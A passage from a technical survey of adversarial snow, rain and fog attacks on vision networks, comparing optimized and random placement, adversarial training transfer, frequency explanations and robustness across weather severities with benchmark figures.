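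A position gradient avoids most of this growth. One forward and one backward pass through the network give the direction to move each particle, no matter how many there are, but these directions are only valid for small moves.

### Searching over settings that all drops share

An attacker can also keep the search small by describing all the weather with a few numbers. *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth* (2026), which attacks depth-estimation networks, searches over four. CMA-ES, a method that shifts each batch of candidates toward the best of the previous batch, needed 100 tests per image sequence. Two other gradient-free methods had a comparable effect but needed 360 and 440 tests.

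*A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* also uses CMA-ES, to adjust the lighting and the rain settings that all drops share. The attack targets versions of CLIP, a model that labels a photograph by finding the best match among several descriptions. The table shows the percentage of 300 photographs, from 30 categories, that each model labelled correctly. For comparison, it includes ITA, an earlier attack that changes only the lighting.

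| Model | Clean images | ITA, lighting only | Rain and lighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/16 | 97% | 46% | 35% |
| Meta-CLIP ViT-L/14 | 98% | 64% | 42% |
| EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | 98% | 84% | 58% |
| OpenAI CLIP ViT-L/14 | 93% | 51% | 54% |

On all four models, as on Meta-CLIP, removing the multi-scale raindrops weakened the attack more than removing the lighting did. But against OpenAI's CLIP, ITA did slightly more harm than rain and lighting together.

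The rainy images, with no further optimization, also misled larger models that write captions and answer questions about images. On six such models, the share of correct answers fell by 27–33 points, and caption scores fell by 22–34 points. GPT-4o graded both tasks. The attacker never tested images on these tasks, so the damage can't come from fitting the rain to particular questions or captions. Some of these models use the same image encoders as the attacked versions of CLIP, which probably helps the attack transfer.

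The search doesn't have to involve particles. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) uses a language model to propose changes to a photograph's background, weather or materials, and an image editor to make them. The attack keeps combinations of changes that bring the classifier closer to a wrong answer. With at most 100 tests per image, it fooled eight ImageNet classifiers on 78–98% of images, and successful attacks took 6 to 14 tests on average. The paper doesn't report results for weather separately, so these numbers don't show how well snow or rain would work alone.

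### What random placement achieves

A successful search doesn't show that the chosen positions matter, because the same particles might do nearly as much harm anywhere. Of the attacks that draw weather or dots on the image, only *AdvRain* directly compares chosen positions with random ones, and it gives just a few examples. One random arrangement lowered accuracy by 3 points, another unselected one by 23, and the chosen one by 60. The two unselected arrangements differ by 20 points, so estimating the average effect of unselected placement would take many more draws.

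The search has already tested many random candidates, and the model's average accuracy on them would be a better baseline. It would show what random placement achieves within the regions that Grad-CAM highlights. Comparing it with the average for random placement over the whole picture would show how much Grad-CAM contributes.

*Snowball Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Classification* reports no random baseline either, although its full search tests every feasible position. The share of those positions that fool the network is the success rate of a randomly placed patch. The search adds little on the merge sign if most positions there work, but if only a few do, snow would rarely land in the right place by chance.

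Li and colleagues placed single dots at random to find the ten colours that most often misled a network, but they don't report how often the dots misled it or give a result for six random dots. Liu and colleagues note that few images from their generator fooled a network before they added the classifier to the generator's training, but give no success rate for a single random draw. The paper on the rain attack against CLIP doesn't compare it with unoptimized rain. *PerturbationDrive* (2026), a tool for testing driver-assistance systems, can place drops and flakes on a simulated lens either at random or in salient regions, so it could help with such comparisons.

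The useful comparison for *fakeWeather* would be 151 white pixels scattered at random. In the middle third of the *fakeWeather* snow mask, every block of two rows by three columns contains exactly one flake. If the flakes were random but equally dense, about a third of these blocks would be empty ((5/6)⁶ ≈ 0.33). Random snow would therefore miss some small features that the regular grid always hits, so the fixed pattern could be more harmful than random snow even though nobody fitted it to a network.

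## How sparse snow and rain compare with diffuse perturbations

Snow and rain change a few pixels by a lot, while fog and norm-bounded noise change nearly every pixel. Developers who train networks against attacks mostly use noise, so it matters whether that training also helps against snow and rain.

### Streaks and noise in numbers

A colour image of 299 by 299 pixels has 268,203 colour values, three for each pixel. Suppose 447 non-overlapping streaks, each 10 pixels long, brighten the pixels under them by 0.3. They change 4,470 pixels, or 5% of the image. The table compares the streaks with noise that changes every colour value by 8/255, a common limit in research on adversarial noise. The last column gives the noise level that would match the streaks in each norm.

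| Norm | Streaks | Noise of 8/255 | Noise level that matches the streaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 13,410 | 268,203 | none, if the noise changes every value |
| L1 | 4,023 | 8,414 | 3.8/255 |
| L2 | 34.7 | 16.2 | 17/255 |
| L∞ | 0.3 | 0.031 | 77/255 |

The noise is about twice as large as the streaks by L1, but the streaks are about twice as large by L2 and almost ten times as large by L∞.

Training against L∞ noise of up to 8/255 never includes a pixel change as large as 0.3. An L2 limit allows large changes to a few pixels. One network that Kaufmann and colleagues tested was trained against L2 noise with a limit of 5. Each streak uses 30 × 0.3² = 2.7 of the squared limit of 25, so about nine streaks fit within the limit. But L2 attacks usually spread the change over far more pixels, so even nine streaks would rarely appear in training. If noise training protects a network against snow,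 the protection has to extend well beyond the perturbations used in training.

### Networks trained on noise, attacked with snow

Robustness to diffuse noise extends partly to snow. The table gives accuracy on the main benchmark of Kaufmann and colleagues. The noise is computed with PGD and has an L∞ bound of 4/255. DINOv2 is a large vision transformer trained on images without labels.

| Network | Adversarial training | Clean images | Noise | Snow |
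|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 76.1% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| ResNet-50 | L∞, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 15.6% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 15.4% |
| ConvNeXt-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.1% | 58.0% | 30.2% |
| ViT-base | L∞, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 27.1% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | none | 87.3% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| DINOv2 ViT-large | none | 86.1% | 15.3% | 14.2% |

Noise training raises ResNet-50's accuracy under Snow from near zero to about 15%, but lowers its accuracy on clean images by 20 points or more. The noise-trained ConvNeXt is twice as accurate under Snow, and it matches the ordinary ResNet-50 on clean images. Its newer design probably explains only a little of this, because the larger ConvNeXt-V2, which had no adversarial training, reaches only 4.0% accuracy under Snow.

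Kaufmann and colleagues recommend L2 training over L∞ training as a baseline because it gives ResNet-50 a higher average accuracy over their eight attacks, 13.9% against 10.0%. Nearly all of this advantage comes from an attack on JPEG-compressed images, and none comes from the snow attack. Under the JPEG attack, the L2-trained network classifies 39.7% of images correctly and the L∞-trained one 6.9%.

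DINOv2's figures are less certain. Its accuracy under PGD noise falls only from 16.7% at 2/255 to 15.3% at 4/255 and 14.4% at 8/255. Allowing four times as much noise should lower accuracy much more, so PGD was probably missing noise that would have fooled the network. When Kaufmann and colleagues tried methods from AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks that adjust their own step sizes, DINOv2's accuracy fell to 0.0% at all three levels. The same methods lowered the L∞-trained ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 only from 38.9% to 33.8%. DINOv2's 14.2% accuracy under Snow may also reflect a weak search, while the noise-trained networks' Snow results are more likely to hold up. Neither guess has been checked, because Kaufmann and colleagues used the stronger methods only with noise.

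One result from the same work casts some doubt on the noise-trained networks too. In the transfer experiment, the adversarially trained Swin-small classified 53.8% of images correctly under noise made for it but only 3.4% under snow, about the same as the ordinary ResNet-50 (3.1%). The settings must have differed from the main benchmark's, but weaker settings would make Swin-small's low score even harder to explain. Protection may depend heavily on how much distortion the attacker can use. Kang and colleagues saw this with Elastic, an attack that warps the image. A network trained against L2 noise seemed to resist small warps well, but tests with larger warps showed that its robustness did not carry over.

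### Snow and Fog

In 2019, Kang and colleagues also tested an attack called Fog, which draws fog with the diamond-square algorithm. The algorithm starts from a coarse grid of values and repeatedly fills the gaps with averages plus smaller and smaller offsets. The attacker optimizes the algorithm's parameters. The resulting fog covers the whole image and varies mostly over long distances.

They scored each network against each attack with a measure called UAR:

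UAR = 100 × (sum of the network's accuracies at six distortion sizes) / (sum of the best accuracies reached by training against that attack)

A score of 100 means that a network does as well as networks trained on the attack itself. L2 training raised the average score over six attacks from 14.0 to 50.7. It substantially improved the score against every attack except Fog, even against Snow, which looks nothing like L2 noise.

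A network can learn to cope with fog, but L2 training doesn't teach it to. Networks trained on fog classified at least 64.7% of images correctly at each of the six distortion sizes.

Training on more noise doesn't always improve robustness to other attacks either. As Kang and colleagues raised the L∞ limit in training, the average score peaked at 42.3 with a limit of 4/255 and fell to 31.8 at 32/255. Training on both L∞ and L2 noise took twice the computation of training on L2 alone and raised the best average only from 50.7 to 50.9.

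The contrast between Snow and Fog is less clear in models that were not adversarially trained. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 15.8 against Fog and 11.9 against Snow. Adding random noise to small patches of the training images raised the Fog score to 23.9 but lowered the Snow score to 10.5. The opposite would be expected if training helped most against the attacks it resembled, because small patches of noise are more like flakes than fog. AugMix, which blends several randomly altered copies of each training image, raised both of the ordinary model's scores by about 13 points, to 28.6 for Fog and 24.7 for Snow.

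In motion estimation tests by Schmalfuss and colleagues, optimized fog changed GMA's prediction by only 0.97 pixels on average, compared with 10.90 for optimized snow. But the attacker had only 60 soft clouds to adjust, compared with 3,000 flakes, and the clouds stayed still in the scene, so they gave no false impression of falling. On real street scenes from KITTI, random fog disturbed SpyNet about twice as much as random snow did (11.48 pixels against 5.49). Schmalfuss and colleagues point out that these scenes have more depth, so fog hides more of them.

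### Why rain still fools noise-trained classifiers

Zhai and colleagues' rain attack seems to contradict the benefit of noise training. They computed rain on Inception v3 and tested it on classifiers trained partly on noise made for other networks (ensemble adversarial training). The rain fooled one of these classifiers on 65.7% of images, while noise from the MI-FGSM attack fooled it on 15.9%.

This comparison shows that a noise-trained network is less robust to rain than to noise, which was also true of every noise-trained network under Snow. Unlike the Snow benchmark, it doesn't show whether the training helped, because that requires comparing networks with and without it. Zhai and colleagues tested Inception-ResNet v2 both ways, using three methods of computing the attack: MI-FGSM, DIM and TI-MI-FGSM, which smooths the gradient over neighbouring positions. The table gives the attacks'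 success rates.

| Attack computed on Inception v3 | Ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 | Ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2 |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, MI-FGSM | 46.4% | 7.0% |
| Rain, MI-FGSM | 50.1% | 59.2% |
| Noise, DIM | 67.8% | 9.7% |
| Rain, DIM | 69.5% | 61.4% |
| Noise, TI-MI-FGSM | 47.9% | 14.8% |
| Rain, TI-MI-FGSM | 74.3% | 63.3% |

Ensemble training stops most of the transferred noise, but its effect on rain is small and inconsistent. Against the trained network, rain works better with MI-FGSM and somewhat worse with the other two methods.

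The choice of method makes little difference for rain against the ensemble-trained network, where success rates range only from 59.2% to 63.3%. Against the ordinary network, they range from 50.1% to 74.3%. DIM and TI-MI-FGSM help an attacker exploit weaknesses that ordinary networks share, and ensemble training seems to remove many of these. Much of the remaining damage probably comes from the rain itself, regardless of how the attacker optimized it. Ordinary rain covering the same area fooled the ordinary Inception-ResNet v2 on 41.6% of images. Zhai and colleagues do not report results for ordinary rain on the ensemble-trained networks, which would show how much of the 59–63% is due to optimization.

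The transfer experiment with Snow shows a similar pattern. Noise made for ResNet-50 lowered the adversarially trained Swin-small's accuracy only from 71.1% to 70.6%, while snow made for ResNet-50 lowered it to 48.4%. Random snow was harmless here, so the loss must come from the optimization, including any brightening.

Kaufmann and colleagues also compared optimized and unoptimized attacks directly, averaged over all eight kinds:

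| ResNet-50 | Clean images | Unoptimized attacks | Optimized attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.1% | 55.2% | 1.6% |
| L2 training | 56.1% | 43.2% | 13.9% |
| L∞ training | 54.5% | 40.6% | 10.0% |

Noise training lowers accuracy under random distortions, by about as much as its lower accuracy on clean images would predict. It helps only when an attacker optimizes the distortion against the network. This fits both the Snow benchmark, where the attacker uses the network's gradients, and the rain experiment, where the attacker never sees the network and the rain is harmful to begin with. This difference in testing explains much of the apparent conflict between them. The type of defence probably matters too, because ensemble training uses noise made for other networks, while the benchmark networks were trained on noise made for themselves.

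### Why noise-resistant flow networks react to snow

The other contrary finding comes from optical flow. *Attacking Motion Estimation with Adversarial Snow* reported that optimized snow considerably changed the predictions of SpyNet and FlowNet2, which had seemed fairly robust to small noise. The 2023 follow-up by Schmalfuss and colleagues compared six networks under snow and under PCFA, a strong attack with L2 noise. The table gives the average change in the prediction, in pixels.

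| Network | PCFA noise | Random snow | Optimized snow | Difference between the two kinds of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpyNet | 7.83 | 6.75 | 9.94 | 3.19 |
| FlowNet2 | 11.77 | 11.95 | 16.83 | 4.88 |
| GMA | 12.83 | 4.14 | 9.85 | 5.71 |
| RAFT | 12.96 | 5.03 | 10.32 | 5.29 |
| FlowNetCRobust | 13.82 | 10.29 | 16.28 | 5.99 |
| FlowFormer | 14.68 | 3.27 | 7.10 | 3.83 |

FlowFormer is the most vulnerable to noise but the least disturbed by snow, and FlowNet2 drops from second best under noise to worst under snow. However, SpyNet, the most robust to noise, is still among the less affected by snow, and FlowNetCRobust does badly under both. The rank correlation between the noise and optimized snow columns is about −0.3, where −1 would be a complete reversal. With only six networks, a value like that could easily arise by chance.

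Most of the reversal appears before any optimization. Random snow disturbs FlowNet2 almost four times as much as FlowFormer. If anything, the extra change from optimizing the snow tends to be larger for networks that are more vulnerable to noise, with a rank correlation of about 0.4. Subtracting the effect of random snow from that of optimized snow is a rough measure, and it probably understates the effect of optimization on FlowNet2, whose predicted motion grows under random snow. Even so, these results don't support the idea that resistance to noise makes a network easier to attack with snow.

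The six networks also differ from the classifiers in that none was defended by adversarial training. FlowFormer did train with random noise, yet it was the most vulnerable to PCFA. SpyNet and FlowNet2 resist noise because of how they work, and Schmalfuss and colleagues attribute their trouble with snow to the lack of detail in their motion estimates, which spreads a flake's motion into the background. That explanation has no clear counterpart for a classifier, which outputs a single label.

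Differences in attack strength seem less important here. I-FGSM, the other noise attack in the comparison, can change each pixel by at most 0.005, one-sixtieth of the change in the streaks above. It still altered GMA's prediction by 11.40 pixels, more than optimized snow did. Stronger or weaker snow would shift all the snow results, but it wouldn't obviously change which networks are most affected.

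### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency, which describes how quickly brightness changes across an image, may explain the difference between Snow and Fog. Fine grain has high frequencies and a smooth haze has low ones. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) proposes that training with noise makes a network rely less on high frequencies and more on low ones. The network then copes better with changes to fine detail and worse with changes such as fog.

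They tested this by adding one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, always with the same L2 norm. An ordinary network made many errors at all but the lowest frequencies. Adversarial training greatly reduced the errors at high frequencies but added some at the lowest. With random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made less than half as many errors as the adversarially trained one. Loss of contrast is also a low-frequency change, and at its most severe level, adversarial training reduced accuracy from 85.66% to 55.29%.

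Where snow falls on this scale depends on its density and the size of its flakes. If flakes brighten a fraction p of the pixels by an equal amount v, the share of the perturbation's energy (its sum of squares) at frequency zero, meaning a uniform change in brightness, is

(pv)² / (pv²) = p

The streaks in the example above cover 5% of the image, so only 5% of their energy goes into brightening the picture evenly. For a uniform grey veil, p is 1 and the share is 100%. The rest of the snow's energy follows the shape of a single flake when the flakes lie at random. For a soft flake with a bell-shaped profile of width σ, the energy at frequency f falls off as

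e^(−4π²σ²f²)

At f = 0.25, the frequency of a pattern that repeats every 4 pixels, a flake with σ = 0.5 has about 54% as much energy as at the lowest frequencies, but a flake with σ = 2 has only about 0.005%. Small flakes therefore resemble noise, while large ones are closer to fog. A rain streak is long and narrow, so it contains high frequencies across its width and mostly low ones along its length.

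If the flakes in Snow are small, this would explain why L2 training helps with Snow but not with Fog. L2 training should then protect less as the flakes grow, which could be tested by changing the size of the filter that draws them.

But frequency can't be the whole explanation. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average frequency content as fog. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but did worse on fog, with accuracy falling from 96.1% to 90.9% for the lightest fog and from 74.3% to 46.3% for the heaviest. Evidently, training against one perturbation may not protect against another with the same spectrum. *Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions with Frequency Biased Models* (2021) suggests that such noise destroys the statistics of natural images, which low frequencies dominate.

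The trade-off may also be avoidable. *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training* (2022) found the same loss of low-frequency robustness after adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but its own training method gave a network considerable robustness at both low and high frequencies.

In *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a ViT-B/16 on images with random blur or random noise. Despite the word "adversarial" in the title, they did not optimize these corruptions against the network. Training on the strongest blur raised accuracy on blurred images from 64.9% to 75.3%, but training on either corruption made almost no difference to accuracy on the other.

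Gao and colleagues call blur a low-frequency corruption, so they interpret this result as a failure to transfer between frequencies. By Yin and colleagues' measure, blur is a high-frequency change, because a blurred image differs from the original mostly in lost detail. Training on noise should then have helped with blur, as it often did for the networks in their study. The transformer was fine-tuned only briefly, on 10,000 images, which may be too little to change which frequencies it relies on. It also lost no accuracy on the other corruption, so it showed no sign of the trade-off.

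Noise attacks may work differently on transformers. *Intriguing Frequency Interpretation of Adversarial Robustness for CNNs and ViTs* (2025) found that they harm transformers mainly through low and middle frequencies, which is not the case for convolutional networks. Training on such noise might therefore protect transformers against large flakes or fog better than it protects convolutional networks. The noise-trained ViT-base and ConvNeXt-base have similar accuracy under Snow, 27.1% and 30.2%, so the transformer shows no advantage there. Fog would be a better test, but it is not among the eight main attacks in the 2023 benchmark.

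### Hiding what the network needs

Flakes may also cause errors by covering the part of an image that determines its label. Small perturbations leave every part visible, so training on them would give a network no practice at recognizing a dog with its eye covered or a sign with its text hidden.

Thin streaks can't hide much, though. In the example image, a region of 20 by 20 pixels has on average about 20 brightened pixels out of 400, or two streaks. The texture underneath also shows through when a program adds streaks to the photograph's pixel values. Suppose neighbouring pixels have values of 0.3 and 0.5. Adding 0.3 gives 0.6 and 0.8, which still differ by 0.2. An opaque grey flake with a value of 0.7 brightens the two pixels by the same amount on average but removes the difference.

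Kaleidoscope, the polygon attack in the benchmark by Kaufmann and colleagues, hides much more of the image than Snow does. Noise training barely helps against it, raising ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.0% to 0.7% with L∞ training and to 0.3% with L2 training. Under Kaleidoscope, the ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large gets 16.1% right and the noise-trained ConvNeXt-base gets 2.5%, but under Snow the ordinary network gets 4.0% and the noise-trained one gets 30.2%. By this comparison, Snow behaves more like noise than like an attack that hides large areas. The result also fits the frequency explanation, because large polygons have more low-frequency energy than small flakes.

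Comparing opaque with see-through flakes of the same size would separate the two explanations better, because the flakes have similar frequencies but only the opaque ones hide the picture. In a similar test on optical flow, Schmalfuss and colleagues either added 3,000 random white particles to the frame or blended them in, which hides more of the background. The added particles changed the predictions of all six networks 24–60% more than the blended ones did, so hiding the background evidently wasn't the main cause of harm. But adding particles also brightens pixels more, so ruling out any role for hiding would require matching the brightness change.

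L0 attacks, which limit only the number of changed pixels, also produce sparse perturbations. *Sparse-PGD* (2024) tests CIFAR-10 networks with attacks on 20 pixels, about 2% of the image. If all 60 colour values in those pixels change by the maximum of 1, the perturbation has an L2 norm of √60, or about 7.7, many times the usual limits of 0.5 or 1 for training on these images. *Efficient and Robust Classification for Sparse Attacks* (2022) found that adversarial training alone failed to protect networks against L0 attacks on CIFAR and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

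Noise training works better against sparse attacks that must also keep each pixel's change hard to see. In *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), networks trained on L∞ or L2 noise had some robustness to these attacks, although networks trained on the attacks themselves were the least vulnerable. L2 training was also among the best defences against plain L0 attacks on MNIST. How well noise training transfers to snow may therefore depend more on each flake's brightness than on the number of pixels it touches. Faint snow would be closer to the training noise, and bright snow closer to a plain L0 attack.

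A defence against sparse attacks can look more robust than it is, just as DINOv2 did under PGD noise. *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* (2025) reports that networks trained with a one-step L0 attack were only weakly robust to stronger sparse attacks. Earlier training used 20-step attacks, which are much slower.

Tests that cover parts of a picture show more directly how much a transformer depends on a few regions. *CODI* (2026) introduces a training method for self-supervised vision transformers and evaluates it by removing either the patches that received the most attention or patches chosen at random. The method improved accuracy in both cases. The improvement when high-attention patches were removed suggests that training without adversarial noise can make a network less dependent on a few regions. Snow hides much less of each patch than these tests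 do. If a 224-by-224-pixel image is divided into 196 patches, each contains 256 pixels, and streaks covering 5% of the image would change an average of about 13 pixels per patch.

Defences against larger patches may help somewhat against snow, but many assume that an attacker uses only one patch. In *Filtered-ViT*, Khanal, Faid and Narayan (2025) tested four patches at once, each covering 1% of the image, together covering nearly as much as the streaks in the example. Their transformer classified 46.3% of the attacked images correctly, compared with 79.8% of clean ones. It uses a form of median filtering, which replaces a suspicious pixel with a typical value from its surroundings. In a 3-by-3-pixel window, a one-pixel flake changes one of the nine values and a thin vertical streak changes three, so the median still comes from the photograph. A flake large enough to fill the window changes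 the median, and so does fog, which brightens all nine values.

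## Whether training at one density protects at another

A network trained on one amount of snow may later face more flakes, brighter flakes or better-placed flakes. The training could protect against one of these changes but not another, so each needs its own experiment.

### Number, brightness and placement

Nobody appears to have trained a network adversarially at one particle count and tested it at others. Researchers could do so by adversarially training one network with 100 flakes per image, another with 400 and a third with 1,600, then attacking each network at all three counts. Comparing the networks under 1,600-flake attacks would show how much of the accuracy attainable by training at that density can be reached by training with only 100 flakes.

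The choice of budget would complicate the experiment, because under an L2 limit the change allowed per flake depends on the number of flakes. The middle columns of the table are for a limit of 10 and an attacker that changes all n flakes equally.

| Flakes | Change per flake | Total change | Limit needed for 0.5 per flake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5 |
| 400 | 0.5 | 200 | 10 |
| 1,600 | 0.25 | 400 | 20 |

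With a fixed limit, denser snow has fainter flakes but more total light. Raising the limit in proportion to √n keeps the flakes equally bright, but the total light then grows even faster. A thorough test would probably try both a fixed limit and one that grows with √n.

Rain is easier in this respect because the attack by Zhai and colleagues limits the number of drops directly. They could train a classifier at a density of 0.001 and attack it at 0.02 without changing the limits on streak length or brightness. For unoptimized rain, *Physics-Based Rendering for Improving Robustness to Rain* (2019) describes a renderer that can draw anything from light rain of 5 mm per hour to storms of more than 300 mm per hour.

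Testing generalization over brightness is simpler because the number of flakes stays the same and only ε differs between training and testing. To test generalization over placement, a researcher would train on randomly placed flakes, then test on the same number of equally bright flakes placed by an attacker.

Protection should carry over more easily from many flakes to few than from few to many. Suppose the snow starts out black, and the attacker may brighten any flake by up to 0.5. An attacker with 400 random flakes can leave 300 of them black, which amounts to a random scatter of 100. A network that withstands everything this attacker can do will also withstand the sparser snow, at least on average over many scatters. Protection likewise carries over from a larger brightness budget to a smaller one if the larger budget includes everything the smaller one allows. Withstanding fewer flakes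 or a smaller budget does not guarantee that the network will withstand more flakes or a larger budget.

### Snow-trained networks at six budgets

The closest evidence on brightness comes from Kang and colleagues' 2019 work on the original Snow attack. They adversarially trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, giving each network a different maximum distortion size. For every batch, they drew the distortion size ε at random between zero and that maximum, ran a 10-step attack toward randomly chosen wrong classes, and trained only on the attacked images. They found that varying ε improves accuracy under smaller distortions, which suggests that training only at the maximum would protect less well against light attacks.

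Their benchmark figure is called adversarial training accuracy, or ATA. For Snow, it is the best accuracy that any Snow-trained network reaches at a given distortion size:

ATA(ε) = max over networks m of Acc(ε, m)

The table gives these values, and its last column shows how often training with a maximum of 8 would include an attack of size ε or smaller.

| Test size ε | ATA for Snow | Share of training attacks at or below ε, if the maximum is 8 |
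|---|---|---|
| 0.0625 | 84.0% | 0.8% |
| 0.125 | 81.1% | 1.6% |
| 0.25 | 77.7% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 65.6% | 25% |
| 4 | 59.5% | 50% |
| 8 | 41.2% | 100% |

The sizes are unevenly spaced, with an eightfold jump from 0.25 to 2. Accuracy falls by about 3 points with each of the first two doublings and by 18 points with the last doubling. Kang and colleagues chose sizes for each attack to roughly match the ATA values for L∞ noise, but at the largest size ATA is 12.9% for L∞ noise and 41.2% for Snow, so the heaviest snow in this benchmark is much milder than the heaviest noise.

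ATA can't show that any one network is accurate in both light and heavy snow, because the best accuracy at each size may come from a different network. Suppose one network classifies 80% of images correctly in light snow and 10% in heavy snow, while another classifies 30% and 60% correctly. ATA is then 80% and 60%, the same as if a single network had achieved both. The calibration file that Kang and colleagues released has a field for the training run behind each value, which helps to distinguish the two cases.

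The UAR (unforeseen attack robustness) score describes a single network. For Snow, the ATA values in its denominator add up to 409.1, so the ordinary ResNet-50's score of 11.9 corresponds to an average accuracy of only about 8% over the six sizes.

The ATA values also put a lower limit on how well one of the Snow-trained networks generalizes, the one that reached 41.2% at ε = 8. If an attacker limited to ε = 8 can also produce lighter snow, that network must get at least 41.2% at every smaller size, which gives it a UAR of at least 60. Kang and colleagues report that the highest scores against individual attacks were all above 80. For Snow, this means that one network averaged more than 54.5% over sizes from 0.0625 to 8, while the best accuracies at each size averaged 68.2%.

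A single network can thus be fairly robust over a wide range of brightness, but it may have been trained on that whole range. Training with a maximum of 8 includes snow of every tested strength, even if only 3% of the attacks are as light as 0.25.

A network that trained only on light snow could also score above 80. If its maximum size in training was 0.25 and it matched the best accuracies up to that size, it would need about half of the best accuracies at 2, 4 and 8. Reaching those accuracies would be strong evidence of protection beyond the training range, but a network that trained on everything could get the same score.

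The full grid of results, with trained networks in the rows and attacks in the columns, can distinguish them. Six training maxima and six test sizes make 36 combinations for Snow, and in 15 the test snow is stronger than anything in training. The paper includes a grid like this for all its attacks. Kang and colleagues also released the trained networks and the evaluation program, so others can recompute these combinations or repeat them with a stronger search.

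Even the full grid does not measure the effect of density, because the number of flakes does not depend on ε. To test whether protection learned at one density holds at others, someone could adapt the program to draw more or fewer flakes and run the released networks on the resulting images. This would take much less computation than training new networks.

General methods for extending protection beyond the training attack seem to work less well against Snow than against most other attacks. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* adds a training penalty on large changes in the network's response to perturbations. The paper tests this on CIFAR-10 and ImageNette, a small subset of ImageNet, with networks first trained on various attacks. The penalty generally raised accuracy under attacks not used in training, but it lowered accuracy under Snow for many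 of the networks.

### Training on mild or severe weather

Tests with severity levels come closer to what a developer needs to know, although a severity level is not a particle count. Martínez-Martínez, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *From Snow to Rain*, trained small networks to recognize traffic signs in snow or rain of severity 2 or 5, then tested them at every severity from 0 (clean) to 5. The 32-by-32-pixel images come from CURE-TSR, a collection with 14 types of sign.

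They produced the training weather with a generator G, which learned from data how weather changes a picture. It takes a clean image x and latent variables z and returns a snowy or rainy version G(x, z). They compared three ways of choosing z:

- draw it once at random
- draw it ten times and keep the version with the highest loss
- take ten PGD steps to raise the loss

The last of these is adversarial training that uses the generator instead of a drawing program. No attacker altered the test images, so the experiment measures protection against ordinary weather of a different severity. The table gives accuracy at severity 5, averaged over five training runs. Dashes mark combinations where the paper gives no exact figure.

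| Training | Severe snow | Severe rain |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | below 70% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial training on L∞ noise | below 70% | 54.0% |
| AugMix | about 55% | 29.7% |
| Random weather, severity 5 | 76.1% | 59.2% |
| Worst of ten draws, severity 5 | 76.2% | 59.5% |
| PGD on weather, severity 5 | 75.8% | 62.8% |
| Random weather, severity 2 | – | 66.1% |
| PGD on weather, severity 2 | – | 70.2% |

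For two of the methods, training on severity 5 snow gave 2–3 points more accuracy at severity 5 than training on severity 2 snow did. At mild severities, networks trained on mild snow were slightly better, and their confidence matched their accuracy a little more closely.

Training on mild rain protected against severe rain better than training on severe rain did, by about 7 points for both random draws and PGD. Protection can therefore extend well beyond the training severity.

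Martínez-Martínez and colleagues don't explain the reversal. Severe rain may hide so much of a 32-pixel sign that the network learns little from the picture, or the generator may imitate mild rain more accurately than severe rain. Testing the same generated images on people, or comparing them with the real test images, would help decide between these explanations. The result also comes from a single dataset and a network with only two convolutional layers.

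PGD gave no advantage over random draws in severe snow. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.3 points in favour of PGD to 1.9 in favour of random draws, so any real difference is probably small.

With severity 2 training, PGD was 4.1 points better than random draws in severe rain (interval 1.0 to 7.2). Random draws need only about a tenth of the extra computation, because PGD takes ten steps per image. This makes them attractive for ordinary weather, but the test did not measure performance in optimized weather, where PGD training should have its main advantage.

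*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) also tested training with learned weather models on increasingly severe conditions from CURE-TSR. In the hardest conditions, accuracy rose by 5–10% over ordinary training for haze, shadow and loss of colour, but only modestly for rain. The paper's explanation is that rain changes images of signs less than the other conditions do. This fits poorly with the result in *From Snow to Rain*, where a network trained on clean images got only 57.9% right in severe rain, so the two experiments may have used different severities.

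Training on a range of intensities doesn't guarantee better results in real weather. *Rain Beyond Streaks* (2026) trained object detectors on street scenes from the Cityscapes dataset, with synthetic rain drawn evenly from the available intensity levels. No mixture of clean and rainy images consistently improved detection on ACDC, a set of real driving scenes in bad conditions, without making it worse on Cityscapes. Synthetic rain did help networks that label every pixel. Most of that improvement was on roads and sidewalks, which the detection test doesn't include, so wet ground may matter more in these scenes than the number of streaks in the air.

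### Random snow in training, optimized snow in testing

The best evidence on whether training with randomly placed snow protects against optimized placement comes from optical flow. Schmalfuss and colleagues retrained the network RAFT with random snow in none, half or all of the frames from one part of its training data. They tested it on random weather and on weather optimized by their attack. The table gives the average change, in pixels, from the network's prediction on clean frames, so lower numbers mean more robustness.

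| Snowy training frames | Random snow | Random rain | Random fog | Optimized snow | Optimized rain | Optimized fog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.19 | 3.60 | 3.54 | 9.93 | 8.02 | 0.87 |
| Half | 0.91 | 1.66 | 3.52 | 3.76 | 5.96 | 0.93 |
| All | 0.83 | 1.37 | 3.57 | 3.48 | 5.61 | 1.04 |

Training with random snow in half of the frames reduced the effect of random snow by 78% and that of optimized snow by 62%. The attack mostly moves flakes, since its low learning rate leaves their colour and transparency almost unchanged. Training on random snow therefore protects considerably against optimized placement, at least in this task. The attacker still has an advantage, because optimized snow changed the retrained network's predictions by 3.76 pixels, nearly as much as random snow changed those of the network trained without snow.

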